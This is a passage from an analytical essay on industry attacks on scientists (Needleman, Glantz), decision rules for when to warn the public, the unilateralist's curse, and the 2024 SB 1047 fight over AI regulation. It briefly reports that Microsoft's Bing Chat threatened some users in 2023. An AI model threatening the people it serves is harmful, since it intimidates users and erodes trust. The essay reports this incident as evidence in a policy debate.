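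A review of the research in the 1990s estimated a loss of two to four IQ points for each additional 10 µg/dL of lead in the blood. Researchers later pooled seven long-term studies with 1,333 children and found the steepest loss at the lowest levels, about four points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 10 µg/dL. Needleman's conclusion was right, and if anything the danger began at lower levels than his study could show.

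The government acted despite the charges. In 1991, the year Ernhart and Scarr complained, the Centers for Disease Control cut its blood lead threshold for children from 25 to 10 µg/dL, using guidelines that Needleman had helped to draft. It cut the threshold again, by half, in 2012, as Rosner and Markowitz (2012) recount.

### Stanton Glantz

Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, studied second-hand smoke and tobacco politics. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe the industry's campaign against him between 1988 and 1998 in *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Undermine Policy-Relevant Research*. They concede that his role as an author invites accusations of bias, but they rely mainly on about 500 industry documents, so most of the account does not depend on his memory.

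In 1990 Glantz and William Parmley estimated that second-hand smoke killed about 53,000 American nonsmokers a year, 37,000 of them through heart disease. The medical journal *Circulation* published the work along with three critical letters. The tobacco industry had generated all three, but only one disclosed this. Larry Holcomb, a consultant, billed the industry's lobbying group $3,825 for his response. Despite the payment, he made a fair point that the underlying studies had not controlled for confounders such as diet.

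The campaign became more personal after 1994, when Glantz won a three-year grant of almost $600,000 from the National Cancer Institute to study tobacco policy. One of the study's five parts compared the industry's donations to state legislators with the legislators' actions on tobacco. Philip Morris then drafted an "Action Plan" for dealing with scientists, which named only Glantz. It proposed questioning scientists' "credibility and their integrity" and working through outside groups.

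| What Philip Morris proposed | What happened | Evidence of a connection |
|---|---|---|
| Have others run advertisements that would embarrass scientists | In March 1995 a newspaper advertisement attacked Glantz's grant and asked readers to mail it to Congress | The president of a smokers' group that Philip Morris funded ran the sponsoring club; Philip Morris denied involvement |
| Approach allies on congressional spending committees | In August 1995 the House passed a spending bill accompanied by a report against funding the project | Company memos followed the effort, and one asked who in the Senate would push "what we got in the House" |
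| Write to a scientist's dean or department head | In April 1997 the National Smokers Alliance complained to the university's president | A public relations firm had created the alliance for Philip Morris |

Landman and Glantz also link the critical letters of 1991 and 1992 to this plan, which cannot be right because the plan mentions the Republican takeover of Congress in the November 1994 election. The evidence that the companies tried to end the grant is much stronger, because their own staff wrote about the effort at the time.

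The companies helped create what looked like a spontaneous public protest, so legislators could not easily tell how many people really objected to a cancer institute paying for research on campaign donations. A member of Congress could still honestly doubt that the institute should fund such work.

Health organizations supported Glantz, and 29 prominent physicians and academics signed a newspaper advertisement defending him. In April 1996 the institute's director told Congress that it had stopped funding his work on donations. Glantz kept the funding for the rest of the project, and the American Cancer Society gave him $74,000 to finish the work on donations.

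The next dispute was over a 1994 study in which Glantz and Lisa Smith found that smoking bans did not significantly change restaurants' revenues. In 1997 the National Smokers Alliance paid an economist $10,000 for a critique of the study and released it at a press conference. The Alliance also asked the *American Journal of Public Health* to reopen the study. The editor sent the critique to reviewers and rejected it in scathing terms. Glantz and Smith did publish minor corrections.

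The alliance's president next recruited members for a group called Californians for Scientific Integrity, promising them no cost or legal liability. The group sued the university and two state agencies in July 1997, alleging that Glantz had deliberately misrepresented his data. A court dismissed the suit that November and the appeals failed, but university staff had to spend considerable time on testimony and court filings.

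### The price of speaking first

The first person to warn of a danger has only early evidence, so critics can truthfully call it incomplete. That person may also come from another field, because established experts often share the view the new evidence contradicts. Kehoe was right that Patterson knew little medicine, but as a geochemist, Patterson could measure traces of lead that Kehoe missed.

It is also harder to answer an accusation than to make one. Holcomb billed for 17 hours of work, while Needleman waited more than two years for the federal decision. He told Goodman, for *Scientists Exonerated By ORI Report Lingering Wounds*, that he had "no original ideas" while the case was pending. Goodman reports that about 70% of the misconduct cases that reach the Office of Research Integrity end with the scientist cleared, but most of the ten cleared researchers he interviewed said exoneration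 had not completely removed the stigma.

A scientist who warns correctly suffers most of these consequences, while the public gets most of the benefit. Later researchers take less risk, because an attack on one of them cannot discredit a dozen similar studies. Each scientist can therefore have good reason to wait for someone else to warn first, even if all suspect the same danger.

Landman and Glantz argue that harassment could discourage other scientists, especially at small institutions, but they did not measure this, and there is little evidence on how many it discourages. Patterson, Needleman and Glantz all kept working. Bridbord and Hanson name ten scientists and health officials who supported the early rules on leaded gasoline, including Goldsmith, whom the Academy had passed over.

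These examples overrepresent people who fought back, because a researcher who quietly chooses a safer topic leaves no record. In 1943 the neurologist Randolph Byers suggested that undiagnosed lead poisoning might explain some children's trouble at school. According to his memoirs, which Needleman cites, the lead industry's trade association threatened him with a million-dollar lawsuit. Needleman's study came 36 years later, but the shortage of independent funding for lead research could explain that delay even if no scientists were frightened away from the topic.

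### Criticism or retaliation?

Hostile critics with a financial interest can still be right, so their motives do not settle whether they are retaliating. A more useful test is whether better evidence could answer the complaint. Schwartz could test whether age explained Needleman's result by adding age to the model. The approach to Patterson's department chairman was aimed at Patterson's job, so no reanalysis could have answered it.

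Critics should also hold their own work to the standard they demand of others. Ernhart faulted Needleman for leaving age out of his analysis. At the hearing, Needleman pointed out that she had left it out of her own 1981 paper, and she replied that her study was irrelevant.

Federal rules on misconduct excluded honest differences in interpreting data, so the argument over Needleman's model belonged in journals. But if he had chosen children after seeing their scores, as was suggested, that would have been misconduct, and the university was right to check. Still, an accuser should have evidence before making such a charge, and Scarr told the hearing she knew only that Needleman had had the opportunity.

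The toxicologist Deborah Rice chaired an EPA panel on a flame retardant called deca. In 2007 a chemical industry association questioned her impartiality because she had urged Maine's legislature to phase deca out. That was a fair question to ask about a chair. But Needleman (2008), a friend of Rice's, recounts in *The Case of Deborah Rice* that the EPA removed her and deleted all her comments from the panel's report. The agency regularly let industry employees serve as reviewers, so it was treating public advocacy as a worse conflict of interest than working for industry.

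People outside industry have also been accused of retaliation. In 2003, James Enstrom published a study of second-hand smoke that the tobacco industry had partly funded. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, he accuses his critics of trying to suppress findings they disliked. The commentary *Warning* (2007) says that anti-smoking activists shut out Michael Siegel, a longtime ally, after he tried to correct their misuse of research. Both accounts come from people who say they were attacked, so they need the same outside confirmation as Patterson's letter. Enstrom's critics were entitled to ask who had paid for his study and whether he had measured exposure properly. If Siegel's colleagues did shun him for correcting a false claim, that was retaliation, even though they were right that smoking kills.

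## When waiting for more evidence is justified

Critics of the early warnings about lead and cigarettes were often right that the evidence was incomplete. Evidence about a new danger is always incomplete, so the decision to warn people must also depend on how likely the danger is and how much harm would come from a false warning or a missed one.

### How likely a danger has to be

An official who is deciding whether to warn the public can make two mistakes. One is a false alarm, a warning about a danger that turns out not to exist. Call its cost *C*. The other is silence about a real danger, which costs *L*, the harm that a warning would have prevented. If the danger is real with probability *p*, a warning has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and silence has an expected cost of *pL*. Warning is the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as:

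*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, applies the same method to the decision whether to skate on a frozen lake. The skater multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each choice, and picks the choice with the higher total.

If silence about a real danger does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for warning is 1/21, or about 5%. An official who warned at that threshold would be wrong 20 times out of 21, but the one correct warning would prevent as much harm as the 20 false alarms caused. A run of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that a government is too quick to warn.

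A ban needs more evidence than a warning because a needless ban costs much more than a needless warning. In the invented example below, a warning prevents half of the harm and a ban prevents all of it. For simplicity, the table omits the cost of a measure that turns out to be necessary.

| Choice | Cost if the product is harmless | Cost if it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 40 |
| Warn | 1 | 20 |
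| Ban | 20 | 0 |

Warning is better than doing nothing once the probability of harm passes 1/21, or about 5%. Moving from a warning to a ban adds 19 units of loss if the product is harmless and prevents another 20 if it is harmful, so a ban makes sense only when the probability is above 19/39, or about 49%. Between 5% and 49%, the official should warn people and leave the product on sale. Someone who says the evidence is too weak for a ban may be right, but that isn't a reason to oppose a warning.

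The rule does not need precise numbers. If *L* is anywhere from 10 to 100 times *C*, the threshold for a warning is between 1% and 9%. Judge Wright reasoned similarly in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* when he held that a more severe harm can count as a danger at a lower probability. Deciding whose costs to include is harder. A cigarette company would count its lost sales in *C*, and British ministers counted lost tax revenue, but a smoker deciding whether to quit has no reason to count either.

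### What waiting costs

An official is justified in waiting for a study only if its results could change the decision and the benefit of a better decision outweighs the harm people suffer in the meantime.

Suppose, in the example above, that the official thinks harm is 30% likely, and that the best available study could only move this estimate to 15% or 45%. The official would issue a warning but not a ban in either case, so the official has no reason to wait for the study.

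Now suppose that a three-year study would settle the question, and that the 40 units of harm would occur evenly over 20 years. If the government could not reverse a ban, banning the product immediately would have an expected loss of 14 units (0.7 × 20). Staying silent until the study ended would have an expected loss of only 1.8 units (0.3 × 6), so it is worth waiting before imposing the ban. Warning people during the study would reduce the expected loss further, to 1.6 units, because the warning would halve the harm. The case for a warning is stronger when the study takes longer. With a ten-year study, the expected loss would be 6 units for silence and 3.7 for a warning.

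A government can act first and study the question afterward if it can easily reverse the measure. The 1925 conference endorsed something like this when it supported the halt in sales of leaded gasoline while the committee investigated. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes another example. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until scientists could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

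In both cases people stopped the risky activity while they waited for an answer. Under the Kehoe rule the activity continued, so every year of waiting meant another year of exposure. Waiting also has no benefit if nobody is doing research that could answer the question. The government funded no follow-up to the 1926 report on leaded gasoline, so its decision to wait produced no independent evidence.

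### Should scientists weigh the consequences?

Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists cannot avoid moral judgments about this risk. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". He compared a claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison with a claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. A reasonable person would want much better evidence for the claim about the drug.

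Jeffrey replied that scientists should report the probability of a hypothesis rather than accept or reject it. Suppose a test finds no live virus in a sample of polio vaccine. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a veterinarian wants to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a scientist who declared the vaccine safe or unsafe would mislead one of them. If the scientist instead reported the probability that the vaccine was safe, both could decide for themselves.

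Rudner had anticipated this argument. He said that a scientist who reports a probability accepts the hypothesis that the probability is correct, which also requires judging whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities, but he admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports a hypothesis, and it did not match how scientists work. Physics textbooks, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability.

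The philosopher Heather Douglas points out in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists make choices long before they report a result, and that those choices affect the probability the public hears. Her main example is a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical scientists fed rats dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Pathologists have examined the same slides of the female rats' livers at least three times and counted different numbers of tumors. In the third examination, which the paper industry requested in 1990, seven pathologists could not agree on every slide and settled their disagreements by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the recount.

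A pathologist who counts every doubtful growth as cancer will make dioxins look more dangerous and may cause needless regulation, but counting them all as harmless may leave people exposed. Hiding which rats received dioxins would normally prevent pathologists from favoring one result, but here the higher doses had caused visible liver damage, which could reveal which rats had been dosed.

The study was also too small to detect rare effects, as was Kehoe's 1925 examination of 30 men. With about 50 female rats in each group, it could easily miss an increase in cancer of one rat in 100. A scientist who reported a safe threshold from these results would be taking a risk on behalf of everyone exposed to low doses.

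Douglas concludes that scientists must consider the consequences of error when they make such choices. *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) concedes that a critic had refuted some versions of this argument, but maintains that no formal method can remove the trade-offs.

Jeffrey's advice is still the better starting point for advising the public, because people with different things at stake can use the same estimate. Douglas's objection means that scientists should also show how their choices affected the estimate. The pathologists, for instance, could have published two counts, one treating every doubtful growth as cancer and one treating none as cancer. A government worried about public health and a company worried about needless rules could then have argued openly about which mistake was worse.

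### Acting before the science is complete

Austin Bradford Hill, who had studied smoking with Richard Doll, took up the same problem in a lecture to doctors in January 1965. In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), he discussed nine considerations to weigh before concluding that one thing causes another, including the strength of the link and whether different kinds of studies agree. He did not think any of them could be strictly required.

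Hill's most striking example was a nickel refinery in South Wales, with about 1,000 workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer, compared with about one expected from national death rates. Another 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when even one such death would have been unusual. All the extra deaths were among men who worked in the chemical processes. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, and until shortly before the lecture no animal experiment had supported the finding. Hill thought nobody in his audience would hesitate to call this proof of a serious hazard.

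He also rejected what he called "the vague contention of the armchair critic" that some unknown factor might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Like Cornfield, he thought any such factor ought to be easy to find. He was more cautious about heart disease, which killed smokers at no more than twice the rate of nonsmokers, because differences in diet or exercise could more easily explain a gap of that size.

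Hill addressed the question that divided Rudner and Jeffrey by separating the scientific judgment from the decision to act. *A path forward in the debate over health impacts* quotes him as saying that scientists should judge evidence on its merits, regardless of the consequences, but that in real life people also had to consider "what flows from that decision". He would have restricted a drug for morning sickness on fairly slight evidence, because little harm would follow if he was wrong. He wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes they enjoyed, even though he had done so much to show that smoking kills. This fits the decision rule, because forcing people to quit burdens them much more than warning them does.

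*Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* gives a similar example, a minor food additive that a government might ban on weak evidence. In *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, Phillips and Goodman (2004) complain that later researchers turned Hill's nine considerations into a checklist and overlooked his advice about costs and benefits.

He ended by admitting that all scientific work is incomplete and that later research may overturn it. But he added that this does not give anyone "a freedom to ignore the knowledge we already have" or an excuse to delay action that this knowledge seems to call for (quoted in Rosner 2015).

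S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that insisting on scientific proof always leads to "inaction and delay", and that guilty parties usually respond this way first. Green had seen how a tobacco company answered charges against it, but "always" is too strong. It is reasonable to demand something close to proof before taking a very expensive and irreversible step. Fisher also demanded near certainty about smoking, and he probably believed what he wrote.

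### When the danger was not real

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918–1919, and every new strain that scientists knew of had caused a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million for vaccine to immunize the whole country.

Hansen and Tickner (2013) write in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, that the epidemic never came. About 40 million people received the vaccine, and one in every 100,000–200,000 of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The government suspended the program in December and later faced more than 4,100 lawsuits.

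By the decision rule, the vaccination program was a better decision than it seemed afterward. The 1968 influenza pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented a loss of that size, the original budget of $135 million was justified at any probability of an epidemic above 3.3% (135 ÷ 4,035). The program actually cost about $225 million, including the lawsuits, which raises the threshold to about 5.4%. If the vaccine had prevented only half the loss, the threshold would be about 10%. These figures count injuries only in money, but Ford's advisers had good reason to think that the probability of an epidemic was higher than any of these thresholds.

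A stronger objection is that the officials neglected an alternative. One member of the vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed this. The program's leaders did have a serious reason to reject the idea, because most of the vaccine in the 1957 pandemic had arrived too late. Within months, however, British researchers gave the new virus to six volunteers, and four developed only minor symptoms. Six people are too few to show how dangerous the virus was, but waiting is most valuable when new evidence is arriving this quickly.

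Some writers think governments often overreact in this way. An earlier European Environment Agency report, in 2001, had covered only dangers that governments ignored for too long. Its editors had invited industry representatives to suggest cases of unnecessary precaution but received no suitable examples. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched the literature and interviewed experts, including some from industry. They found 88 cases that someone had called an overreaction, and checked each against later research:

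| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government had regulated it | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| A false alarm that led to government action | 4 | Saccharin |

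Besides swine flu, the four false alarms included saccharin, irradiated food and a corn disease. The United States required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, after it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the way it causes cancer in rats probably does not apply to people. Food regulators were slow to approve irradiation, which kills bacteria, even though it was safe for consumers. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected the disease to destroy much of the crop, but the disease did far less damage than the year before.

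Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms should not stop governments from taking justified precautions. One persuasive part of their evidence is that almost a third of the risks in their 88 cases turned out to be real, even though most of the cases came from writers who were looking for examples of overreaction.

Their total of four is less persuasive because their definition excludes many false alarms. They counted a case only if a government had regulated the risk and there was at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. This standard is a milder version of Touart's 1925 demand for proof of safety, and it is part of the reason 32 cases remained undecided. Some classifications are also debatable, such as listing monosodium glutamate, a flavoring that food regulators generally consider safe, as a real risk.

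Excluding alarms that did not lead to regulation matters most when deciding whether to warn people. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Large studies found no such link, and health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, but vaccination rates in Britain fell. The critic Roger Bate, quoted by Hansen and Tickner, argued that precautionary campaigns against vaccines can kill children. He was right that a false alarm can kill people. When it does, *C* may be close to *L*, and a warning needs much better evidence. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, the count would be 15 false alarms and 28 real risks, with most of the other cases still undecided.

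Other critics of precaution say it deprives people of useful products. Cambridge Network reports the criticism that it is a blunt instrument for attacking new technology. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently, and refer readers to a published discussion with one of their critics, Cox. Even a perfect classification could not show how often warnings are wrong, because the cases were not a random sample of warnings.

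### When one person can act for everyone

False alarms are more likely when many people can each raise one. Bostrom and colleagues call a more general form of this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five people independently consider an action that would do more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one acts is 41%. With 20 people, that chance would be 88%. None of them has to be selfish or reckless, because the action goes ahead if even one person overestimates its value enough.

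The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winning bidder may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them, but Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, released a few in 1859, thinking they would do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

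They propose that people in this position should be more reluctant to act alone. These people could, for example, share their evidence or agree to follow a majority vote. In the example with five people, a vote would reduce the chance of a mistaken action from 41% to less than 1%, because a majority would have to be wrong.

Majority voting also stops correct warnings, though. Suppose a danger is real but hard to recognize, so each of the five has only a 30% chance of seeing it. The chance that somebody warns the public is 83% if each can speak alone, but 16% if three must agree first.

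Whether each person should be free to warn alone or should need majority agreement depends on how harmful silence would be. Suppose that a danger has a 20% chance of being real, that silence about a real danger does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, and that each person has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm if the danger is not real. If *C* is the harm from a false alarm, the expected harm is about 1.0*C* when each person can speak alone and about 3.4*C* when a majority must agree. The unilateralist's curse applies to actions that do more harm than good, and when silence is harmful enough, allowing several people to warn independently does more good than harm.

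The calculation also assumes people make their mistakes independently, but if a company controls the evidence, everyone may make the same mistake. Five health officials who all relied on Kehoe's laboratory would not have had five independent opinions about lead, and a vote among them could only have confirmed his. The model also assumes everyone wants what is best for the public, but a company protecting its sales may not. Bostrom and colleagues admit that deferring to existing institutions can mean deferring to biased ones.

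They also describe the reverse problem, in which any one person can block a good action. If five organizations all have to approve a necessary warning, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 41% chance that the public never hears it. A company or institution whose established position a warning would threaten can similarly block the warning if it alone has the data.

Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own proposal. People who acted against the wishes of their peers seem to have done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War, probably against the judgment of most others who had access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue that acting alone has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember the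 successes better than the failures, and nobody has made a fair count of both.

A published warning is also easier to correct than most of their examples. Nobody could take back the rabbits, but other scientists can test a claim about a chemical. The MMR case shows that correction can be slow, so a scientist with weak evidence should still ask colleagues to check it before going to the press, without giving the product's manufacturer a veto.

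### Telling an honest call to wait from a strategic one

People ask for more evidence for different reasons. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes opposition to precaution partly to companies worried about short-term costs and partly to scientists who sincerely want very strong evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe calls for more evidence as an established way to delay rules on tobacco and fossil fuels. Outsiders cannot see motives, but they can check what the people asking for time do with it:

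| What someone who honestly wants to wait would do | Leaded gasoline | Cigarettes |
|---|---|---|
| Say what evidence would be enough | Kehoe promised to end sales if anyone showed an "actual hazard", but did not define one | Little asked for "direct experimental evidence" but refused to fund animal experiments |
| Support research that could provide it | Kehoe did decades of research, mostly on adults, but argued against repeating his costly experiments | The industry's committee paid for much research but did not sponsor epidemiology |
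| Accept precautions in the meantime | Ethyl stopped sales during the 1925–1926 study, then resumed them without the public follow-up that the committee wanted | The companies kept advertising |
| Apply the same standard to both sides | Kehoe wanted scientists to investigate any substitute first, although TEL had gone on sale without such a test | The companies dismissed statistics about thousands of patients but publicized cases of lung cancer in nuns |
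| Publish unwelcome results | Kehoe reported that one volunteer kept accumulating lead | Reynolds left data about carcinogens in smoke unpublished |

The cigarette companies fail every test. The lead industry's record is mixed, which fits the evidence that Kehoe believed his conclusions while depending on the industry for money.

The first test is the most useful, because someone who cannot say what would change their mind has given no reason to expect the waiting to end. It is also one of the easiest to apply while a dispute is still going on. Anyone at the 1925 conference could have asked Kehoe to define an actual hazard, and Little's contradiction was on the record by 1960.

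Unpublished results are much harder for outsiders to discover. Bero quotes a 1986 memo by J. K. Wells, a lawyer for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. Wells advised that the way to keep useful information from people suing the company was for its affiliate, British American Tobacco, to get good lawyers and stop producing such information in other countries. The public learned of memos like this only through leaks and lawsuits, years after the decisions they described. A company's refusal to let outsiders see its data is a warning sign that people can notice sooner.

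Casper and colleagues also treat undisclosed financial interests as a warning sign. This is reasonable, but that test alone would have misclassified Fisher, who kept quiet about his consulting work but argued his case openly. Mattison and Schneider, who attacked "alarmists" in 1950, failed a different test by accepting weak evidence that moderate smoking was harmless. Honest people can fail one of these tests through carelessness or stubbornness, so a consistent pattern of failures is better evidence of strategy than any single failure.

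Critics with ulterior motives can still make valid points, as tobacco companies did when they argued that studies of second-hand smoke had misclassified some smokers as nonsmokers. An official who concludes that a company is stalling still has to estimate how likely the danger is, because companies may also stall over products that turn out to be harmless.

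## The dispute over how much evidence AI policy needs

In 2024 California's legislators had to decide how much evidence of danger they needed before regulating the largest AI models. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have made developers test these models for catastrophic risks, adopt safeguards and include a way to shut the models down. Developers could also have been liable if someone used a model to cause grave harm. The bill's supporters and opponents were arguing about a kind of catastrophe that no AI model had yet caused.

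### The fight over SB 1047

On August 7, 2024, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, sent Wiener a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties or help create weapons, but "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation. Her stronger argument was that the bill would judge developers partly by standard tests and official guidance that did not yet exist, so even a careful company could not be sure it had complied.

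A week later, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. They said it offered "very little public safety benefit", according to Government Technology. Roll Call (2024) lists Google and the open-source organization Mozilla among the other opponents. In a joint letter published by the trade association NetChoice (2024), the signatories objected that the bill regulated how companies developed models instead of how people misused them.

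The supporters included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI. With two other professors, they called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it would not require developers to get a license (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*).

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he wanted any California rules to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and did not say what evidence short of a catastrophe would be enough. He also objected to the bill's focus on the most expensive models. Small specialized models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, while a large model doing something trivial would face strict standards. This was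 a reasonable criticism of the bill's design, and it did not depend on how likely a catastrophe was.

Wiener denied that the bill lacked an empirical basis. In a statement published by the California State Senate, he said that the companies themselves acknowledged the risks and that nobody could enforce their voluntary promises.

### Measuring the risk that AI adds

Five days before the veto, 17 researchers, most of them at American universities, had published an essay on the same question, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They defined neither phrase. Their position is one form of evidence-based AI policy, the view that strict AI rules should wait for, or rest on, strong evidence of the risks they address.

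They expected much riskier models in the near future and wanted a system of early warnings. They also supported transparency requirements and suggested a registry of capable models. They recommended studying marginal risk, the risk an AI model adds to that already posed by older technology such as search engines. If one would-be poisoner in 10,000 succeeds with a search engine and three in 10,000 succeed with an AI model, the marginal risk is two in 10,000.

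Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), used this idea to argue against new laws. He had told a Senate forum that doomsday predictions "risk inciting unnecessary panic" (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023), much as Fisher had warned of "frantic alarm" over cigarettes. After the veto, he wrote in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that lawmakers should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks". His firm later made a similar demand in its proposals for federal law (a16z, *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It’s Used*).

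Marginal risk is worth measuring, because a law that treats AI as the source of a danger already present in any library will waste effort. But marginal risk, like the relative risks in the smoking studies, depends on the comparison group. Suppose each new model makes an attack 20% more likely to succeed than the previous one did. No single model would look alarming next to its predecessor, but after ten models the chance of success would be about six times as high (1.2^10). Bommasani and colleagues avoid this problem when they compare AI with search engines, but Casado compares it with "existing computer systems", which already include AI. Kehoe made the same kind of mistake when he used people who already had lead in their blood to define a normal level.

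Casado also cited false alarms. He said many people had called OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet stronger models had since done little harm. He added that nobody had found a meaningful example of faked videos swinging the 2024 presidential election. These are good reasons to check new warnings carefully, but he needed much less evidence to conclude that AI "appears to be tremendously safe". He cited self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, which show that AI can be useful but not whether it helps people make weapons.

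### Why the existing evidence is skewed

Casper and colleagues accept that policy needs evidence. They object to relying on the evidence that happens to exist, because it is not a fair sample of the risks.

One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's search assistant Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, although a report would have helped other researchers.

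Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but the model may still associate that group with worse jobs or traits, which is harder to detect. Laboratory tests can also mislead. Researchers who examined tests of whether models were harmless found that many mostly measured how capable the models were.

A good safety record is weak evidence about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986. Even with a one-in-20 risk of disaster on every flight, a shuttle would have had a 63% chance of completing nine flights safely (0.95^9).

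Casper and colleagues also doubt that AI researchers look hard enough for harm. They cite a study of 100 influential papers from 2008 to 2019, which found that the papers discussed performance far more than users' rights or ethics. Hiscott (2025) reports in *Smokescreen* that only 2% of the papers mentioned any possible harm. The papers predate today's chatbots, so the figure may not hold for newer papers.

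Finally, the companies pay for much of the research. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, in which 88% of AI faculty and 97% of ethics faculty had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. Those figures can include people with only one old grant or job, and a few elite universities may not represent the rest. The study also did not show that the money changed anyone's conclusions. But funding might shift a field without changing anyone's conclusions. In Holman and Bruner's model, a company does this just by funding scientists whose methods already suit it.

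### Rules that produce evidence

In the most important part of their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what a developer may build or sell, from process regulation, which covers how a developer works and what it must document or report. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation.

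"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" concedes that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. But it argues that when nobody understands the risks, governments have more reason to adopt process regulation, which makes companies record and report what they know. The paper lists 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registering the largest models, letting outsiders assess them, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By the paper's count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the US federal government had adopted one, an institute to study AI safety.

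One of their proposals would let courts compare a company's safety records with those of its competitors. Without a duty to keep records, companies have a reason to write less down, because an engineer's email about a hazard may help someone sue them. Lawyers commonly warn companies about this, and the Brown & Williamson lawyer J. K. Wells had the same worry in 1986. If every developer had to document its risks, a company could no longer protect itself by staying ignorant.

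This argument fits the decision rule for warnings, since a cheap measure is worth taking even when the danger is fairly unlikely. But Casper and colleagues are too quick to call the cost of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", because a small company would find it harder than Google to pay for an outside assessment. Lofgren's point about missing tests also applies, since a required assessment that relies on poor tests can falsely reassure people, as Detroit's interviews with men who handled leaded gasoline could in 1925.

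Casper and colleagues also answer the worry that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. They argue that if this happens, it will be because the reports persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy should not be kept from such information. This is a good answer to anyone who says that policy should follow the evidence.

SB 1047 contained both kinds of rules. According to the newsletter Transformer, it would have required companies to write and follow safety plans, without dictating what the plans should say. Lack of evidence was a poor reason to reject that requirement, but a better reason to question the liability rules, which could have discouraged companies from releasing models that anyone can download and modify.

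### The charge of hidden company ties

Casper and colleagues accused five of the essay's 17 authors of failing to disclose ties to companies that AI rules might affect. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice president for AI research, and Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had each co-founded a company. The essay had listed only their universities and research institutes.

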